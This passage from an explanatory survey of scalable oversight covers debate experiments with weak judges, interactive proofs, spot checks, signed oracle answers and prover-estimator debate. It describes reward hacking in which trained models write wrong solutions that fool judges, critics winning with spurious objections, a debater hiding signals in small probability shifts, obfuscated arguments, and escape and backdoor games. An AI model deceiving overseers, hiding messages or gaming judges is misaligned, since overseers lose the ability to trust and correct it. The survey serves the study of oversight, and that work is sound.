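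Second, the judge has to test what the critic says, not just report it. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The solver's program rejected s only if it was smaller than n or above the maximum, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's samples and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried a new case with n = 3 and s = 3. The judge rejected the program because it failed to reject this case, even though the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5.

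In another problem, the program was right for every input except zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed to this case but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly described the program as handling zero separately and printing 1. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Claude Opus read the transcripts and rated whether each judge had done its own checking. Nobody has tested how well these ratings agree with human ones. The drop from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is probably too large to be due to rating errors, but smaller differences could be.

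With only five pairs, the evidence for the two conditions is weak. Both conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable ones. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge would have done worse by adopting its critic's verdicts, so its failure to check them may not have hurt its average performance much. The two null results only make it unlikely that debate helped those pairs by more than about 3 to 5 points.

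The gain from debate also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues had instructed the larger Qwen judge to treat the solver's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. When they removed these and other sceptical instructions, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate hardly changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. When Qwen3.5-122B judged instead, with the original instructions, the gain was only 3.3 points, because the stronger judge needed less help from a critic.

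The reason the sceptical instructions did so much harm is unclear. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say the instructions made the judge reject many more right answers without catching many more wrong ones. But after consultancy the judge rejected only 35 right programs in every 1,000, and avoiding all of those mistakes would have raised its score to 0.73. It scored higher than that with the simpler instructions, so it must also have accepted fewer wrong programs. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse with the simpler instructions, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

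### One critique is enough

In the three successful pairs, the critic's first message accounted for nearly all the gain. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a short version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening message. The judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly between the two versions. For the larger Qwen pair, the short version scored 0.85 and the full debate 0.83. The short version also used about half as much text and cost about a third as much per problem.

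Elasky and colleagues found that a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution, was not an effective substitute for a critic. With the second consultant added, the larger Qwen judge's score did not change significantly, and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points.

If this holds for contracts, the owner can ask a second assistant once whether it agrees with each claim and why, then check its objections against the pages it cites. She does not need to stage a long debate or tell the assistant to argue for a fee.

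Even a critic that is free to agree sometimes invents errors. In the programming experiments, critics rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases, usually after working through the code incorrectly. In one example, the critic skipped a step that lowered a counter and concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. When the solver pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same calculation. Invented errors were much rarer on the puzzles (under 2%), perhaps because it is hard to make a false rule plausible when the judge can compare it with several examples.

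### Why the judge's own questions add so little

Elasky and colleagues left out the judge's questions after seeing no significant effect in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B. They do not publish the figures, so the questions may have a small effect. But Kenton and colleagues' comparison of one round with three also suggests little or no effect, as do the human debates in which Khan and colleagues found no benefit from the judge's questions.

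A weak judge may not know where to look for errors. Elasky and colleagues' analysis of judges' mistakes fits this explanation. In 89% to 100% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong puzzle solution, they had checked it against the solver's rule without properly testing the rule. In 35% to 70% of the cases where they accepted a wrong program, they had tried only examples that the solver or critic had supplied. A judge working this way would probably ask about the parts of the solution it was already examining. The judge of the tree problem could have asked the solver to explain each sample again, and every answer would have been correct.

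A critic gives the judge something specific to examine. Elasky and colleagues describe this as turning a judgment about a whole answer into a smaller claim that the judge can check. An objection can help even if the critic later drops it. In one puzzle, the solver claimed that the output contained several copies of the input grid, and the critic questioned this but later dropped the objection. The judge returned to it, found that the input appeared only once in each of the five worked examples, and rejected the solution. In the consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge had accepted the solution after checking only cells the consultant had already checked.

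Pointing to the right place is not enough, though. In the case of the program that failed only at zero, the critic had named the exact input, and running the short program on it by hand would have settled the matter. Critics also don't always find the right place. When they wrongly agreed with a solution, they had usually adopted the solver's approach. In the earlier experiment with expert-level questions, Haiku chose which claims to challenge and still accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. These analyses cover the judges' verdicts, not their questions, so nobody has shown directly that the judges asked about the wrong things.

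The tasks may be another reason. Questioning the solver can bring out information that the judge lacks, but here the judge already had the whole problem and the whole solution. It lacked an independent check, and the solver's reply could supply only more of the solver's own reasoning. In the story experiments, by contrast, judges often asked for the right evidence and the consultant withheld it. The owner is somewhere between these two cases, because she has the contract but hasn't read the schedule.

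Asking the solver to defend its answer can also make a judge more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it is right. Elasky and colleagues compared judges who saw only the solution with judges who also read the solver's defence of it.

| Judge (puzzles) | What the judge saw | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Solution only | 13.3% | 10.8% |
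| Gemini 3 Flash | Solution and defence | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Solution only | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Solution and defence | 27.7% | 2.5% |

The figures are shares of all solutions, right and wrong. The defence reduced total mistakes because it helped both judges recognize right solutions they could not have produced themselves, but it also led them to accept more wrong ones. A user who most wants to avoid accepting a wrong answer could therefore do worse by reading the explanation than by judging the answer alone.

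### What a lie would earn

None of the experiments with people included a group that heard one advocate without asking questions. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) made this comparison in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong way to score a protocol. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered over 90% of a sample of their school mathematics questions, so a judge that believed everything would have scored well while giving the system no reason to tell the truth.

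They therefore test each question twice, with the system arguing once for the right answer and once for a wrong one, and compare how strongly the judge believes it each time. If the judge gives the truthful system a probability of 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge that always believes the system scores zero. For their main results, they used a version of this score based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2:

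| What the judge had to go on | Advantage of truth over deception |
|---|---|
| A debate | 1.37–1.42 |
| Only its own opinion | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| One consultant, with questions | 0.28–0.37 |

Letting the judge ask questions thus removed most of the advantage of telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the interaction made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the two systems also had different instructions. Under the consultant's instructions, its arguments did not have to be correct and its only goal was to convince the judge. The system that gave a single argument received the debate instructions, under which an opponent would argue for the other answer. The prospect of a reply may have made its lies less bold. With only 100 questions and one judge, the experiment is better evidence for a new way of scoring protocols than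 for the claim that letting the judge ask questions does harm.

### Wider gaps and training

The gap in ability between judge and system is likely to grow as systems improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this gap through four games in which an overseer model tries to catch or resist another model. The overseer judges a debate, looks for the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, searches code for a planted backdoor, or tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulation. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten times out of eleven.

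Engels and colleagues then calculated how well a chain of overseers could bridge such a gap. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and the chain fails if any step does. Using lines fitted to the results of these games, they estimated that the best chain for a total gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, 13.5% with Mafia, 10.0% with code and 9.4% with the simulated escape. Debate did best partly because more capable models were better at judging but no better at defeating the judge as debaters. The estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows.

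None of these experiments trained the models further, but developers also want to use the judge's verdicts to train systems. A system trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. When the judge read only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. When the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward if the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer.

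Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also did not decline later, as it did without one, and this matters more to a user. On tasks with no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, and might release a system that had become worse at the task but better at convincing weak judges much like the owner who would be questioning it.

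Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for an even weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals, but their models had not been trained with rebuttals. The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but risked cutting explanations that the judge needed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

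## What can be guaranteed with one questioned system and with two

Experiments show how often a judge was right about particular models, but a more capable model might mislead the same judge in new ways. Computer scientists have therefore looked for methods of questioning that work against any system, however capable or dishonest. This section follows *Trust but Verify* in calling the system that makes a claim the prover and the judge who questions it the verifier.

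Such an exchange is an interactive proof if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small probability.

### Catching a liar with one calculation

Suppose the owner's contract offers two optional services and charges a fee if she takes at least one. There are four combinations, and three trigger the fee. The assistant claims that all four do. She could check all four herself, but with 30 services there would be more than a billion combinations. An interactive proof lets her test the claimed total while applying the fee rule only once.

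She first writes the rule as a formula. Let x be 1 if she takes one service and 0 if she doesn't, and define y the same way for the other service. Then x + y − xy equals 1 when the fee is due and 0 when it isn't. She can also evaluate the formula at numbers that don't represent choices, such as x = 57, which lets her detect the lie.

1. She asks the assistant to add up the rule for y = 0 and y = 1 and give her the result as a formula in x. The right answer is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of x, or 3 in total. To support its claim of 4, the assistant has to send something else, such as 2x + 1.
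2. She draws a random whole number from 0 to 100 and puts it in place of x. Say she draws 57. The assistant's formula gives 115, whereas the right one gives 58.
3. She asks for the rule at x = 57 as a formula in y. The right answer is 57 − 56y, but its values for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to only 58. The assistant needs 115, so it sends 57 + y.
4. She draws a random number for y, say 20. The assistant's formula gives 77, but the rule itself gives 57 + 20 − 1,140 = −1,063. She rejects the claim.

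Each formula the assistant sends must describe a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula matches the right one for at most one of the 101 numbers she might draw. The assistant avoids detection only if she draws such a number in one of the two rounds, which has a probability of less than 2%. Greater intelligence doesn't improve its chances, because it can't predict her draws.

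With 30 services she would need 30 rounds instead of a billion checks, and a wider range of numbers would keep the risk low. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof, based on this kind of method, of a famous result called IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. An example is whether one player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Shamir proved that the two sets are the same, so a verifier with little computing power can check the answer to any of these questions by interrogating one untrusted prover.

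### When the claim depends on someone's judgment

Suppose instead that the fee is due whenever a lawyer would call the chosen combination unusual. In the theory, the lawyer is an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can compute from first principles. A database or a set of company records can also be an oracle. The owner can ask the lawyer about taking both services, but the lawyer's judgment is not a formula, so she can't ask about x = 57 and y = 20, which makes the last step of her check impossible.

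The theorem IP = PSPACE gives no guarantee for most of what people ask AI systems to do, because those tasks depend on human judgment or outside records. A cleverer proof could not extend the guarantee to such tasks in general, since Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation can consult certain oracles.

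Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that questioning one system is not enough in general. Imagine that a business owner can accept a contract only if her lawyer approves each of its 1,000 clauses, and the lawyer rejects one. Her AI assistant carries out the review correctly, except that it records this rejection as an approval. Everything else follows from the recorded answers, so questions about the assistant's reasoning reveal nothing. The owner can find the false entry only by asking the lawyer about that clause. If she asks about 20 clauses, she has a 2% chance of including it. To be nearly certain of finding it, she would have to ask about nearly all of them, which means doing almost the whole review herself.

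The proof uses an oracle that answers at random, so that one answer gives no clue to another. In that setting, no method of questioning a single prover can verify every computation with far fewer oracle queries than the computation itself needed, even if the prover has limited computing power. Lawyers are more predictable, since one who rejects a clause will probably reject a similar one, and the theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts that use such patterns. But the owner's question is close to the case the theorem covers, because "Leaving costs nothing" depends on every page of the contract, and a single schedule makes it false.

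### Spot checks and a commitment

Spot checks work if a few wrong answers can't change the conclusion. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if its output stays the same when up to a certain share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 customer reviews and claims that most of them complain about late delivery, when only 40% do. To support this claim, it has to misreport more than 1,000 reviews, or 10%. Reading 29 reviews at random gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one of these. The same number would be enough for a million reviews, because only the share of false answers matters.

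Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is not very reliable. They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with honest mistakes, which tend to be scattered, but helps less with a liar who chooses where to lie. If three lawyers review each of the 1,000 clauses, the assistant needs to falsify only two of the 3,000 opinions to turn one rejection into an approval, which is an even smaller share than one in 1,000.

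The assistant must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the user will check, as with the owner's random checks of the summary. The user could ask for the full list in advance, but for large computations the list is too long to read. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover, which plays the assistant's role, commit to its answers with a short Merkle hash.

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same code. The assistant computes a code for each answer, joins the codes in pairs, computes a code for each pair, and repeats the pairing until one code remains, which it sends to the user. This takes 14 levels for 10,000 answers. To reveal one answer later, the assistant sends it with 14 neighbouring codes, and the user recomputes the codes up to the final one. If the assistant has changed the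 answer, her result will differ from the code she received earlier.

The full protocol has three steps:

1. The prover commits to the complete list of questions it put to the oracle and the answers it received.
2. It proves that it has a list that matches the commitment and leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

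Without the proof in step 2, the assistant could commit to an accurate list and announce a total that doesn't follow from it. Existing cryptographic methods can provide this proof because the oracle's answers are now data in a list. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't rely on a hash function and is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. It takes more rounds, and more checks if some questions to the oracle depend on its earlier answers.

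They found another way round the impossibility for oracles whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree, like the formula for the fee. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point and asks the oracle for its answer there. Even one false answer makes the committed answer polynomial differ from the right one at almost every point, so this single query almost always exposes it. This method doesn't require robustness, but the oracle has to answer questions at points that correspond to no real question. Any database can be extended to do this, provided that the verifier trusts whoever computes the extension, but nobody knows how to extend a lawyer's answers in the same way.

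### Rewinding the system

Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of a cryptographic commitment. The prover works out its list of answers but does not send it. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Each restoration removes any trace of earlier questions, so the prover's answers can't depend on them, just as if it had written down the whole list beforehand. The verifier uses the same technique to test whether the claimed result follows from the list.

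For robust computations, this limits the chance of false acceptance to one in three, and repeating the procedure lowers it further. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations with up to 67 million oracle queries, where the oracle was a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. The verifier needed about 76 queries to reduce the chance of false acceptance to about one in a trillion. Verifying was faster than running the computation directly when the computation made more than about seven million queries, and took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. However, 76 random checks can give that much certainty only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, so these computations must have been very robust.

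Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly reset the conversation before each of their 48 unrelated questions. Users can approximate this by going back to an earlier message and asking something different. But the guarantee fails if the system can keep notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, and many assistants have a memory or access to files. The owner also doesn't run the supplier's assistant, so she can't be sure that anyone has restored its state.

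### Signed answers

None of this helps when a single schedule is decisive, but digital signatures can. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies oracles that attach a signature to every question and answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. To record the lawyer's rejection as an approval, an assistant would need her signature on an approval she never gave, so the method works even when one answer decides everything.

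Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, use signed oracle answers to build short proofs that the prover can update as a conversation continues. Users and auditors can check these proofs without consulting the oracle. When the answers are unsigned and the computation is robust, their method requires a secret key that hides from the prover which answers the verifier will check. They also prove that, under fairly broad conditions, verification can't work with only a few oracle queries if the choice of which answers to check is public.

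A signature shows only that the lawyer gave an answer, which may be wrong. Someone also has to decide in advance which questions the review must include. If the procedure doesn't require the assistant to consult the schedules, the assistant can skip the one with the fee and still produce a valid proof.

The supplier might also say that the schedule is confidential and offer to prove its claim without showing it. Chiesa and colleagues show that this is impossible in general when the claim depends on an oracle, even with two provers. One reason is that the owner would have to show a lawyer the clause to check what it means. With signed answers, the supplier could prove its claim without revealing the schedule.

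### What an opponent adds

An honest opponent makes robustness and signatures unnecessary, because it can point to the false answer. In the review of 1,000 clauses, the opponent names the clause the assistant misreported, and the judge asks the lawyer about that one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows how this works when the lie is a total rather than a single entry, using an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all.

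Alice has to say how many primes are in each half, and she claims 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The upper half has only 10, so Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice then has to split that range, and at least one of her two new counts must also be false. Bob points to a half with a false count, and they repeat this until, after seven splits in total, a single number remains, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. A judge who chose the halves at random would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 91. For numbers up to a million, 20 splits are enough.

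Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play on both sides, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE. Unlike the result for a single prover, this still holds when the claim depends on an oracle, because the judge's last step is an ordinary question, such as whether a lawyer would approve a certain clause.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, since Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show where lying is harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful. Two copies of a model that consistently misreads the schedule, for instance, would make the same mistake, so neither would point it out.

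### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

A dishonest debater can also adjust its story as the debate goes on. Suppose the assistant says that leaving costs nothing, and its opponent then produces the schedule. The assistant replies that by "costs" it meant only charges under the notice clause. If the opponent had asked about the word earlier, the assistant might have chosen another meaning that seemed safer at the time.

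In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed letting a debater put such questions to an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning turned out to be convenient. In *LM vs LM*, by contrast, a separate examiner asks the questions. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, debaters and the judge can question several copies that have no contact with one another. Developers can create such copies by running the same model more than once or by removing the earlier messages from its input.

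Cross-examination allows a simple protocol when the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. One debater writes out its reasoning in full, the other names a single step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win without doing much more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

People, however, don't all answer a question of judgment the same way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a longer protocol. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One of the researcher's instructions is to leave out studies with clear flaws.

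1. The system doing the review states the probability that a person would say a certain study is clearly flawed, say 75%.
2. The two sides draw a random number between 0 and 1 to settle the step. Each gets a number from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two and drop the whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed.
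3. The cross-examiner can stop the debate if it thinks that the 75% is wrong. Otherwise the system moves on to the next step.
4. If the cross-examiner stops the debate, the judge puts this one question to a sample of people. The system wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%, and the cross-examiner wins if it is not.
5. If the cross-examiner never objects, the system's final answer stands.

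The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can make the result more reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount of human judgment needed as "constant" because it does not depend on how long the review is. It does depend on a number K, which limits how far small errors can add up. If the probabilities at every step are off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most K points. When K is 1, settling one dispute under the published formula takes about 20 million human judgments, with a margin of error of 0.17 percentage points. The constants in the formula were presumably chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far fewer judgments.

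People make these judgments only during training. When someone later uses the system, no person judges the debate, and the user accepts the answer unless the cross-examiner objects. Both systems must therefore have learned to predict human judgments accurately. The reviewing system must also write out its reasoning in steps that people could check in full, given enough time. If people are consistently wrong about what counts as a flaw, the debate will reproduce their mistake.

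### What an honest winner can still do

The margin of error in step 4 leaves the system some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the system can use this freedom for a purpose of its own while still winning with a correct answer. For example, it could raise each probability slightly to signal "yes" to some unrelated question, or lower it slightly to signal "no". Each change is too small for the judge to rule against the system.

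A single small change conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Halving the size of the changes cuts the information per round to about a quarter, so the system would need about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript contains, not whether a judge would notice it or be influenced by it.

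The same worry applies to how a system chooses among true statements. An assistant could give the owner the right answer about the fee and support it with facts that make a competitor's contract look worse. Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner also look for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This leaves the system less room to send hidden signals, but it takes more of the judge's time and doesn't fully remove the problem.

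### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out a complete argument that people could check takes a lot of work, so ideally the debaters would expand only the parts in dispute, as Alice and Bob do with the primes. But a dishonest debater can then split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent can't tell which one is false, even when both sides know that one of them must be. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and it came up in experiments as well as in theory.

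Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 plausible steps, and exactly one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has to guess which step to challenge, with only a 0.1% chance of picking the flawed one. If the challenged step is correct, the judge rules for the liar. Rejecting every argument in which nobody can find a flaw wouldn't solve the problem, because that would also reject honest arguments that have no flaws.

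*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

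A simplified example shows why this removes the liar's advantage. Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Suppose Alice wins or loses points according to how far off his figure was, and she says that the probability of a subclaim she picked at random is too low. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and she gains 10 points. Once in ten times, it is false and she loses 90. On average, she gains

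0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

Alice could do better only if she knew more than Bob about which subclaims were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't beat on average, without needing much more computing power than she has. Their proof constructs Bob's strategy after Alice's is fixed, by playing her against herself many times. The guarantee therefore applies to what two systems can learn in training, not to any particular conversation.

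This protection can make honest provers lose. Suppose all 1,000 steps of a sound argument are true, and a dishonest Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. Each figure is so close to correct that Alice has little to object to. But if the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be only 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. If she has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. The protocol thus allows more false rejection in order to avoid false acceptance.

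Software tests are a good example of stable evidence. If Alice's program passes many overlapping tests, it probably works even if Bob has doubts about any one of them. An argument is much less stable if it concludes that leaving the contract is free because none of its ninety pages contains a fee, since a mistake about any one page would defeat it. But Alice needs only one stable argument. The supplier's written confirmation, a separate search for payment terms and a standard template for such contracts might together provide one.

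The theory is still changing. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and corrected it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists further open problems. An honest Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately herself to know which of Bob's estimates to dispute, and researchers would like to weaken this requirement. The protocol also has no counterarguments or cross-examination, and it is not yet clear whether they can be added without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

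### What each approach assumes

Most of these guarantees also assume that the judge makes no mistakes when checking, but the theory by Zhang and colleagues allows for human error.

| Approach | The systems | The task | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical interactive proof | One, which may lie and have unlimited computing power | Fully defined by mathematics, with no oracle | Keeps random choices secret until each question |
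| Spot checks with a hash commitment | One, which may lie but can't break the hash | A small share of wrong answers can't change the result | Can put a few random questions to the oracle |
| Oracle with algebraic structure | One, which may lie but can't break the commitment | The oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial | Can query the oracle at a random point |
| Rewinding | One, which may lie but has no memory outside the saved state | A small share of wrong answers can't change the result | Controls the machine that runs the system |
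| Signed answers | One, which may lie but can't forge signatures | The procedure fixes which questions to ask, and the oracle signs its answers | Trusts whoever signs |
| Original debate | Two with unlimited computing power, one arguing for the truth | Splits into smaller claims, down to one that is easy to check | Is right about the last claim |
| Debate with a cross-examiner | An honest side that predicts human judgments well, and separate copies of both | Reasoning that people could check in full, in which small errors don't add up | Can sample enough reliable human judgments on one step |
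| Prover-estimator debate | A prover that estimates probabilities well, and an estimator with similar computing power | Has at least one stable argument for the right answer | Is right about the last claim |
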